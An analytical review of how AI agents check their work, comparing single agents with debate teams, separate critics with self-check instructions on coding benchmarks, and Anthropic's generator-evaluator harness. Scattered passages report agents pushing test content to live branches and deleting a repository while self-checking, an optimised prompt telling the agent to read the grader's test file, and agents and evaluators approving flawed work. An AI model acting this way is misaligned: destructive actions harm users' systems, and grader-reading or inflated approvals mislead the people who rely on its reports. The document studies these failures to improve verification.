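None of these systems uses the usual loop, in which a critic returns a verdict and the generator revises. The skeptic lists possible pitfalls without seeing a draft. Debate comes closest, but its critics see only the other agent's final answer, not its working, and return only an improved answer. The published critique template omits the question, though the program may supply it some other way.

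The single agent could use the whole thinking-token budget in one call, while each team divided the same budget among its members. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
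| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has a clear lead over the sequential team. On MuSiQue's 1,175 questions, with 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a team. In 23 of those 124, the right answer was in the team's reasoning but not in its final output. The aggregator's instructions forbid it to solve the question itself, which probably contributed to these errors.

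Debate came closer to the single agent, trailing it by 3 points at 1,000 tokens and by less than 1 at 5,000. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) explains this sort of pattern with a model in which an agent's reading and thinking share a window of W tokens. If the question takes q tokens, each message from another agent takes m, and there are n agents, each agent has about W − q − (n − 1)m tokens left to think with. With a window of 1,000, a question of 100 and messages of 150, each of five debaters has 300 tokens left, while an independent voter has 900. In their experiments, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 matched settings, and the gap nearly closed when the window was large. Tran and Kiela didn't count reading against the budget, but their teams also had to split the thinking budget, which matters less as the budget grows.

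### Where the teams caught up

At a budget of 100 thinking tokens, most of the teams were ahead of the single agent, but the budgets weren't equal in practice. On FRAMES, the reported thinking token count for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 84 as a single agent and 281 as the sequential team. Tran and Kiela also consider 100 tokens too few for useful reasoning.

The clearest exception is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models. On MuSiQue with a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. The single agent scored 45.5% when it was also told to compare interpretations of the question before answering, and the remaining 1.5-point gap could be chance. With the DeepSeek-trained model on the same questions and budget, debate scored 6 points lower than the plain single agent.

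Tran and Kiela gave the systems equal caps on thinking tokens, but the systems didn't use them equally. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES and a cap of 10,000, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and debate used 4,061. This makes the single agent's results look better, since it usually did as well with far fewer tokens. It also makes debate's win with Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to interpret, because the reported thinking tokens for debate were about three times those for the single agent. Even those counts are doubtful, since Gemini's reported totals at high budgets were several times larger than the visible reasoning.

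### The argument from the data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Mutual information, I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The argument has three steps:

1. The writer of M had only C to work from. Once C is known, M therefore adds nothing about Y.
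2. It follows that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). This is the data processing inequality.
3. Any method of answering from M can also start from C, by first writing M and then continuing in the same way. So the lowest possible error rate from C is no higher than the lowest from M.

Suppose the answer is yes only if exactly one of two independent facts is true, and each is as likely to be true as false. An agent with both facts can always answer correctly. If it passes on only the first fact, the next agent will be right half the time, however it guesses. If it passes on the answer instead, the next agent can always be right too. An agent that receives a message can therefore do as well as one that has both facts, but not better.

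The proof is correct, but it covers only messages computed from the generator's context, C. A critic that runs a program or opens another document adds information from outside C. The token budget is part of the experiments, not the proof.

### Real readers and ideal ones

The bigger problem is that the data processing inequality limits only what the best possible reader could achieve. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) write a planner's risk of error as V(H) + e(H), where H is the information available, V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. The inequality restricts V(H) but not e(H). Reviewing the same information can reduce only e(H), while reading a new record can also reduce V(H).

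In Tran and Kiela's experiments, V is arguably zero for every team. Each question has one correct answer, so an ideal reader who knew all the facts would need only the question, and the teams' aggregators and judges receive the question too. If so, all the errors in the table belong to e, and the inequality doesn't apply to e.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show how processing can help a reader with limited computation. Decrypting a message adds no information in the mathematical sense, because the encrypted message and its key already determine the plain text, but it makes the message far easier to use. Their theory also requires that a reader can ignore an input, which guarantees that more input never hurts. Language models have no such guarantee. An ideal critic could read the generator's reasoning, disregard it, and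 reach the same verdict as a critic in a fresh context, but a real model can be misled by text it has already written, and instructing it to disregard that text may not work.

So the objection succeeds against the theoretical argument, since withholding text can improve a real model's judgement.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models use context imperfectly, and they tested the effect of damaged context by letting Qwen3-30B think about MuSiQue questions, corrupting its thinking text, and having it answer from the result. With clean text, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. When they replaced 70% of the thinking text with random tokens, the single agent fell to 20.0% and the team stayed at 22.5%. Masking 70% of the words put the team about 1 point ahead. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of the text or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences.

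These tests show that a team can be more robust than a single agent when noise damages its reasoning, perhaps partly because the messages between agents were not corrupted. But random tokens are very different from a fluent, mistaken argument for a wrong answer, so the tests do not address the objection about misleading text.

### When the history gets long

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replied to this argument with a task where the conversation history does hinder the model. The model had to track a ledger's exact running balance, one transaction per call, with some transactions referring back to earlier ones. One system kept everything in a single conversation. The other started a fresh conversation every five transactions, with a short note from the previous one. Both used gpt-oss-20b with the same token limit for each step.

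| Transactions | Right final balance, one conversation | Right final balance, fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 50 | 4 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| 100 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The agents that read the notes did better, although the notes couldn't contain more information than the full history. At 100 transactions, the two systems generated about the same number of tokens.

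Anchan and Sen work out when this should happen. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token in the context raises the log-loss of a step (minus the logarithm of its chance of success) by λ. A handoff note is s tokens long, and the information it loses costs h in log-loss. If a fresh agent takes every step, the fresh agents win once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk).

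With their illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400, the threshold is 21.5 steps, so fresh agents do better from 22 steps onwards. If λ is zero, meaning that accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, fresh agents never do better. Tran and Kiela's short questions are probably close to that case.

The ledger result supports using fresh contexts rather than separate agents, since one agent could clear its history and continue from its own note. The result also does not test critics. Anchan and Sen consider it plausible but not established that a verifier in a fresh context shares fewer of the generator's errors. To test this, they propose running the same verifier prompt on the same drafts inside and outside the original conversation.

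### Accuracy at equal cost, without approval

Tran and Kiela excluded tasks that use tools, and their questions need at most a few thousand thinking tokens. Their results therefore don't carry over to a coding agent that works for hours and can run its own program, where the overhead of a critic is also different. They measured only the accuracy of final answers, and none of their multi-agent systems outputs a judgement of whether an answer is right.

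Mirzaei's results show how much such a comparison can miss. Mirzaei's version of Reflexion has no tests to run, so the model tries again only if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest Qwen model judged itself correct on every question, so it never tried again. On competition maths, it scored 46.0%, against 44.3% for voting at the same cost, a perfectly respectable result. It had also approved all of its wrong answers, which were more than half the total. (The judging prompt was Mirzaei's own, and another wording might have drawn out some rejections.)

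## Self-checking instructions against a separate critic in coding agents

A coding agent works in a sandbox, a disposable computer where it can edit files, run commands and read the results. The agent can test its work there, and a critic with access to the same sandbox can test that work too. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising such checks on seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5.

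Two of the benchmarks have automatic graders. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server or rewriting a COBOL program in Python. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent bug reports from open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its fixes. Each model attempted about 30 tasks from each benchmark, three times under each design.

### Who checks, and when

The designs fall into four layers.

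- Initial instructions: before starting, the agent gets the general instruction from the first section, about 80 words of advice to run the finished work and fix any defects. One design puts this in the system message, and another adds it to the user's request.
- Reminders: while the agent works, the harness inserts up to four messages with an instruction to run what it has just changed.
- Completion gates: when the agent stops, the harness sends one more message and accepts whatever the agent delivers next. Some of these messages ask for another check. Others just claim that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete".
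- Independent review: when the agent stops, a critic in a fresh context examines the work and returns its findings.

In the first three layers, the agent checks its own work in its own context. The claim in the rejection message is a bluff, because the harness sends the same text however good the work is.

The critic is always Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the coding models. It receives the task and either the agent's changes or its whole session, including its reasoning. It can run anything in the sandbox but may not alter the work. In the "task-first" designs, it draws up a checklist from the task alone. In the "claim-guided" designs, it also tries to disprove each of the agent's claims. It may mark a requirement as met only after running something that demonstrates it. If the critic objects, the agent revises the work, and in the standard design the harness accepts the revision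 without a second review.

### Average gains and costs

The table shows the average change in accuracy across the seven models, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the baseline. Baseline accuracy was 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system message | +3.3 | 1.08 | +3.9 | 0.94 |
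| Instruction in the user's request | +1.2 | 1.03 | −1.1 | 0.93 |
| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Request to recheck, sent early if time is short | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Automatic rejection (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

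Four other completion gates, not shown in the table, raised Terminal-Bench scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points and changed SWE-bench Verified scores by between −0.5 and +1.5 points.

On Terminal-Bench, agents with a separate critic scored 62.0% to 64.6%, compared with 58.4% for the agent with a self-checking instruction in its system message. On SWE-bench Verified, agents with a critic scored 74.9% to 77.5% and the agent with the instruction scored 74.9%, so one of the four critic designs only tied with the instruction.

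The automatic rejections (d = 1 and f = 1 in the notation of the first section) are a useful control because they contain no information about the work. They still raised accuracy by up to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, nearly as much as the best critic, so much of a critic's benefit there could come from making the agent keep working. The critic achieved its gain far more cheaply, presumably because an approval ends the job and an objection points to a particular fault. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic beat the best rejection design by 3.5 points, so its findings probably mattered more there.

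Review was cheap partly because Qwen3.7-Plus costs about a sixth as much per input token as the two Qwen coding models, though twice as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. The figure of 1.00 must also be partly due to chance, because the critic adds the cost of its own calls and can't make the first draft cheaper, since it starts only after the agent has finished.

### How much the models differed

Across both benchmarks, accuracy rose in 45 of the 56 combinations of critic design and coding model, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 5. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified under one of the designs, while Qwen3.7-Max gained 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench under another.

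Kimi-K2.7-Code has a large effect on the SWE-bench Verified averages. It gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from a critic but only 2.3 from the system instruction. Averaged over the other six models, the critics added between 1.9 and 4.8 points and the 80-word instruction added 4.2, so without Kimi there is little sign that a critic works better than the instruction on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the critics still outperform the instruction when Kimi is excluded.

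The results for single models are noisy. The published changes are multiples of about 1.2 points, which corresponds to one run out of roughly 85. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did better on SWE-bench Verified with the instruction than with any critic, but only by one run each. Even when results are averaged over seven models, the difference between two designs has a standard error of up to about 3 points from chance variation between runs. That is enough to put the instruction's gains in doubt, but not the larger critic gains on Terminal-Bench. Most of the designs also share the same baseline runs, so a baseline that scored low by chance would inflate all of their gains.

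### Games, animations and other visual work

Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a playable brick-breaking game, a cloth simulation and a sales data explorer. Human raters compared each result with the baseline agent's result for the same task, without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

The initial instruction and the reminders each scored −3.2, and the early request to recheck scored +2.7. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8. The best critic design saw only the changes and had to look at the rendered result. For anything that moves, it had to compare two screenshots taken well apart in time, since a single screenshot can't reveal a frozen animation.

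Much of this lead comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71.1 and +92.0 with a critic. The other six models averaged about +11 when the critic saw only the changes and about +13 when it also had to look at the result. When the critic saw the full session, they averaged +4 and +10, respectively. All four averages are still better than those of the self-checking designs, but by a much smaller margin.

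### More rounds and more critics

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tried repeating the review after each revision, and having several critics review the same draft separately.

| Review | Accuracy | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
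| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Running four critics uses less compute than running four rounds because the agent receives all the objections together and revises once. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

With several critics, a single objection sends the work back. Using the first section's numbers, suppose that each critic rejects 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A panel of four then rejects 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% of wrong drafts and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of right ones. With the same generator and reviser, moving from one critic to four raises final accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.4%, because revision repairs more wrong drafts but also spoils more right ones. But the share of approved first drafts that are right rises from 84% to 98%, so a developer who measured only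 final accuracy would miss almost all of the panel's value. The real effect would be smaller, because four copies of one model won't make independent mistakes.

### A missed case in a regular expression

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. In the baseline run, the agent tested its pattern on 39 examples and declared the task complete after they all passed, but the pattern failed the grader.

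In the run with a critic, the agent also tested its pattern and stopped. The critic then tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and got no match. It reported that the work met seven of the eight requirements and that the match had failed because the date came before the address. The agent revised the pattern, tested it on a similar line and still got no match. It debugged the pattern over several more turns and saved a version that passed.

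The critic contributed one well-chosen test. Running it required no special access, and the same model, MiniMax, came up with a similar test in a different run without a critic. In that run, the harness sent the false rejection message, and the agent ran 26 more tests, all of which passed. It then tried a line with the date first, found the fault and fixed it. So MiniMax could find this error without a critic, but it had stopped testing too early and needed a prompt to continue.

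### A correct diagnosis that came too late

Another task is to write a Python function that runs several jobs at once, up to a limit, and lets each job finish its cleanup if the user cancels. GLM-5.2's own tests showed that cleanup wasn't running, and it changed the code. The critic then started some jobs and cancelled them. The limit on simultaneous jobs worked, but no job completed its cleanup, and the critic told the agent that the cleanup code started but did not finish. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished a repair, and the work failed the grader.

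The baseline agent failed the same task, so the accuracy figures show no benefit from the critic. But the baseline run ended with a message that the function was done, supported by a list of passing tests, while the run with the critic ended with a correct but unresolved objection. Someone deciding whether to use the code would much rather have the second result.

Some self-checks damaged the work. On a task to deploy a website from a Git repository, Kimi, when asked to recheck its work, pushed test content to the live branches, left it there, and failed. On the same task, Qwen3.7-Max, following the initial instruction, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the site. The critic's prompt rules out such accidents by forbidding changes to the work and confining test files to a temporary folder. A developer could give a single agent the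 same rule, or a copy of the sandbox to test in.

### Agents already check

The initial instruction adds little partly because agents usually check their work anyway. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on Terminal-Bench with a harness that never told them to verify a finished solution. For each run, they rebuilt the sandbox as it stood when the agent first had a complete solution and ran the official grader on it. They used other models to label, from the transcripts, what the agent's own checks had found.

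The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. Their checks exposed 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. These rates are almost the same as those of the useful critic in the first section, so a self-audit that runs the work can do much more than approve it. But only 32% of the first solutions were right, so a solution that passed these checks was correct only 52% of the time. When an agent found a real error, it fixed it about half the time.

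GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the strongest commercial models tested, though since superseded, caught only 50% and 58% of their own wrong solutions. They repaired more than 70% of the ones they caught. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, caught 70% but repaired only 24%. Perhaps the stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest are harder to find.

An agent told to check its work would therefore probably have done so anyway. The instruction could help more by improving the agent's choice of tests. Zhang and colleagues did find room for more checking earlier in their baseline runs, where only 6% to 14% of edits were followed by a recognised check before the next edit. That may be why reminders sometimes improved accuracy while reducing how much text the agents wrote.

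### What the comparison leaves open

The critic had a fresh context, different weights and the job of finding faults, and it wrote its own tests. All of these changed together, so the results can't show which kind of independence mattered.

The critic also had much more detailed instructions than the agent. Its prompt, several hundred words long, calls for a weighted list of every requirement, a search for the case where "a passing-LOOKING solution" would still be wrong, and an expected answer worked out independently from the task. It also lists common blind spots, including boundary inputs and targets that the agent silently skipped. The agent's 80-word instructions contain none of this. Zhang and colleagues never gave the agent the critic's checklist to apply to its own work, so some of the critic's lead may come from better instructions.

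Neither the agent's nor the critic's instructions were optimised. The results count against a short, hand-written request to check, but an optimiser such as GEPA might write much better instructions for both.

The choice of tasks affects the size of the gains. For Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with four of the models and chose a mix of tasks that these models usually solved, sometimes solved or usually failed. For SWE-bench Verified, they adjusted the set after seeing baseline results. Choosing tasks this way makes differences between designs easier to detect, but the gain should be smaller for an agent that already solves nearly everything.

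There are no figures for false alarms, either. The critic's prompt requires it to reject work if a test is inconclusive or the task is ambiguous, so false alarms may be common. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short Python programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones and rejected 18% of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but ran the submitted program as given in only one of them. In 168, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran that. So even if a log shows that a critic ran commands, the critic may not have tested the submitted work.

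A critic that can't run code may not help a strong generator. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems, with a reviewer that only read the draft. Review helped when Codex wrote the draft, but when Claude wrote it, neither reviewer did better than Claude alone, and some reviews replaced working programs with broken ones.

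SWE-bench Verified is a doubtful measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Some tests require a function name that isn't in the bug report, so a critic working from that report may rightly approve a fix that the grader rejects. The models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the published fixes from memory.

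### What optimised coding agents have achieved so far

We lack a comparison between a well-optimised single routine and an equally well-optimised critic. Trivedy (2026) provides some evidence on the single routine, reporting in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that LangChain's coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 through changes to the harness alone. Self-verification was only one of those changes.

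In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to tune a GPT-5.5 agent's prompt on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, raising its score on them from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added 10 new tasks, the tuned agent scored 54.5% on the full set, below the original agent's 56.8%. On the new tasks alone, these scores work out to 7 successes in 20 runs for the tuned agent and 10 in 20 for the original. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and now included lessons named after individual tasks. One lesson was to inspect the file "/tests/verify.sh" before starting, which means reading the grader if the file is there.

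RELAI.ai's optimiser did better in the same experiment, reaching 72.7% on the full set before any tuning on the new tasks. It added code to the harness that looks for available tests and runs checks before the agent may finish, without using a separate critic. The margin is uncertain because there were only 22 tasks with two runs each, and the vendor was testing its own product. Still, the gain over the original agent is larger than Zhang and colleagues' average gain from any critic.

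Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) offer a better model for the experiment in *VERSE*. Their optimiser improves a coding agent's harness using 110 training tasks and chooses the final version on 50 validation tasks. They then test it on 108 newer tasks not used in the search. The best version solved 42.3% of these, compared with about 34% for the initial harness. The optimiser can edit prompts, tools and the order of steps, so the gain does not come purely from better instructions. Still, it is about as large as the gains from Zhang and colleagues' critics on Terminal-Bench, and nobody knows whether using both methods would combine their gains.

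### The experiment that would close the gap

A suitable experiment could go like this:

1. Divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets, as in the VERSE study, and keep the graders' files out of the sandbox.
2. Optimise a single routine and a critic's prompt with the same number of rollouts, and allow each to spend the same amount per task.
3. Run one generator on every test task. Save a copy of the sandbox when it first stops, and grade that draft without telling any agent the result.
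4. Continue from identical copies in different ways. In one, the generator audits its draft under the optimised instructions. In others, the critic is the same model in a fresh context, or a different model. One copy gets only a false rejection, to measure the effect of extra work.
5. Record each verdict before revision starts, then grade the final version.

Because all the checks use the same drafts, their detection and false-alarm rates can be compared directly. The same-model critic would show how much a fresh context helps, and comparing it with the different-model critic would show what a different model adds. An optimised routine might also produce better first drafts, which step 4 can't measure, so the experiment also needs complete runs of each system.

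If two systems get different results on 15% of tasks and one is truly 3 points more accurate, an experiment that runs each system once per task needs about 0.15 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. Zhang and colleagues used about 60 tasks in all. Repeated runs help, but they can't fully make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

Good tasks are also hard to find. SWE-bench Pro was meant as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Faulty graders are especially harmful here because if a grader wrongly fails correct work, approving that work would count as a false acceptance.

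### Checks that don't need a model

A developer choosing between a self-audit and a critic may need neither, because ordinary software can check many requirements exactly. For example, it can test whether a file is valid JSON or whether a query finishes within its time limit. These checks take very little computation and give the same answer every time, whereas asking a model adds a chance of error.

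*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks five kinds of check. Assertions with exact expected results come first, followed by rules such as linters and schemas, then slower evidence from tests and deployment. A model acting as judge comes fourth, and human approval comes last, more as supervision than as a check. When a model has to judge, the paper's standard precaution is to split the work between a maker and a separate checker.

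Two failures in Zhang and colleagues' case studies fit this view well. In one, Kimi had to fix a document's layout by swapping words only for permitted synonyms. It confirmed that the document compiled but missed that some substitutions weren't allowed. A short script could have compared every changed word with the list. In the other, DeepSeek V4-Flash made a database query hundreds of times faster and confirmed that the output was identical, but the query was still too slow for the grader. A timer would have caught this, but somebody would have had to supply the time limit, because the grader compared the query with a reference solution that the agent couldn't see. None of the 17 designs requires the agent to pass a task-specific software check before finishing, so the study can't show how much of the critics' gain such checks would have achieved.

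Applying the principle still takes judgement. In the regular expression task, Python could check whether a line matched, but someone had to think of a test that put the date first. Models are useful for proposing such tests. Once a test exists, software can run it on every later version without another model call, but the generator shouldn't be able to delete or weaken it.

The same division can work inside a critic. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) uses fixed rules to select the files to review and the criteria for each, and leaves the remaining judgement to a model. It matched expert-verified review comments up to 2.17 times as well as general coding agents did. The fixed rules made the reviewer more consistent, but it was still not reliable, scoring only 25.1% in that comparison. A harness can likewise use ordinary code to check that a required test has passed before accepting the work, whether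 the test came from a developer, the generator or a critic.

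## Anthropic's evaluator agent, and when it became unnecessary

Most of the coding tasks described so far came with an automatic grader. When someone asks an agent for a complete application in one sentence, there is no grader, so somebody has to open the program and try it. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March, Rajasekaran (2026) gave that job to a separate agent. The post also describes how some of the checking stopped being worthwhile once a better model was available.

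### Three agents and a contract

The first version of the system ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model, and had three agents:

- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Its prompt encourages ambition about features but discourages technical detail, because a wrong detail at this stage would spread into everything built later.
- The generator builds the application in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. It evaluates its own work at the end of each sprint before handing it over.
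- The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would, and also tests the server and the contents of the database.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". In one project, the contract for a single sprint had 27 criteria. When the sprint ends, the evaluator grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of the faults.

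The evaluator therefore helps set the tests before any code is written, unlike most of the critics described earlier. Its bug reports are also evidence of how well self-audits work, since the generator had already evaluated the same work before handing it over.

### A game maker that looked finished

Rajasekaran asked both this three-agent system and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor (for drawing characters and objects) and a test mode for playing the games. According to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took 6 hours and cost $200.

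In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) demonstrated both programs. The single agent's sprite editor had a canvas, a palette and a live preview, but its colour picker showed only black swatches. In test mode, the characters, score and health appeared on screen, but the arrow keys and space bar did nothing because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken.

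The planner had turned the same request into 16 features, including sound and an assistant that generates levels, spread over ten sprints. This time the game worked. The player could move the character, and it collided with walls. Some faults remained, such as a character that overlapped the platform it had landed on, so the evaluator's approval didn't mean the physics was right.

The evaluator found faults including a delete key with faulty logic and a web server that matched addresses in the wrong order. Prabaker says the second fault had passed unit tests.

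It's hard to say how much of the difference came from the evaluator, because the planner, the contracts and the much larger budget changed along with it. Neither account shows that the evaluator caught the fault that ruined the single agent's game. With $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times, and one of those attempts might have worked, though somebody would have had to play the games to find out. A closer comparison would have been a single agent with the planner's specification and an instruction to play its own game in a browser, where pressing one arrow key would have exposed the fault.

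The $200 isn't a fair measure of what a critic costs, either. Zhang and colleagues' critics raised the cost of a run by at most a quarter, so a large part of the $200 probably went on building a far larger program and revising it many times.

### Making an evaluator sceptical

Agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre (the next section covers controlled tests of this). A separate evaluator is still a language model and inclined to be generous to other models' output. But Rajasekaran claims that making it sceptical is "far more tractable" than making a generator critical of its own work, and that the generator then has specific complaints to respond to.

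Even the separate evaluator needed tuning. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong, changed the prompt to address them, and repeated this for several rounds. This is much like GEPA's loop done by hand, with one person's judgement as the metric. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

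A separate evaluator may be easier to tune than the generator because a developer can make the evaluator's prompt harsher without changing how the generator writes code. In a single routine, an instruction to distrust the work might also make the agent abandon good designs or never finish. Prabaker adds that separate roles make it easier to reject a design on which the builder has already done a lot of work. Prabaker also points out that people can recognise flaws in a meal or a painting without being able to make a better one. This is a weaker reason for separating the roles, since a single agent could use the same ability after it finishes building.

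These arguments are reasonable, but neither account describes an equally determined attempt to tune a single agent's self-audit. "Far more tractable" is an experienced developer's impression, and the work on optimisers gives some reason to doubt that hand-tuning is the best way to improve a generator.

### Better designs before any feedback

Before building whole applications, Rajasekaran tried the generator and evaluator on web page design, where no test can determine whether a page is good. The evaluator graded each page on four criteria: coherence, originality, technical craft and usability. Coherence and originality mattered most, because Claude already did well on the other two. Examples with detailed scores brought the evaluator's grades in line with Rajasekaran's judgment.

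Each run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. After each round, the generator either refined its design or started again in a different style. In the best-known example, a website for a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished but fairly ordinary dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms.

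The generator had also received the four criteria, and its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without such prompting. The evaluator had not yet given feedback, so the improvement must have come from the prompt. Even a phrase about "museum quality" designs made the pages look more alike. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put Self-Refine's full requirements in the first prompt.

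The evaluator's scores generally rose over later rounds before levelling off. But the generator was working to raise those scores, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

### What Opus 4.6 changed

Rajasekaran then tried to make the system cheaper. Each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that assumption may be false for a new model. A drastically simplified version did not perform as well as the original and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time.

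During this work, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which it described as better at planning, long tasks and catching its own mistakes. With this model, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build, where it checked the whole application and sent back any faults. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built fewer features without it.

The evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that Opus 4.6 handled well alone, but it still helped on work near the limit of the model's ability. In one test, the system built a browser-based music production program in about 4 hours for $124. The evaluator found faults that a person looking at the screen could easily have missed. In its first report, it praised the design but noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification called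 for both. In its second, it noted that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

The evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't judge the music because it couldn't hear. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the music was poor.

A better model can make the same evaluator nearly useless. Suppose an application has 27 criteria, the generator meets each one independently with probability q, and the evaluator gets half of the failures fixed without breaking anything. The chance that the finished application meets every criterion is q²⁷ without the evaluator and ((1 + q)/2)²⁷ with it, and both approach 1 as q does.

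| Chance of meeting each criterion | All 27 met, no evaluator | All 27 met, with evaluator | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 6% | 25% | 19 |
| 95% | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 76% | 87% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 1 |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. It adds most when the generator often comes close to a complete result, and very little when the task is hopeless or easy. But if the generator that meets each criterion 99.9% of the time is given an application with 270 criteria, its chance of meeting them all is 76% without the evaluator and 87% with it, so the gain is back to 11 points. This is roughly what Rajasekaran means by saying that the boundary moved outward with Opus 4.6.

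There is little evidence for when the evaluator becomes unnecessary. Rajasekaran gives no success rates for the tasks on which it had become unnecessary, and the model and the harness changed at about the same time. One person, who knew which system had made each application, judged most of the results. The music program cost less, but it was a different task, so the difference doesn't measure a saving.

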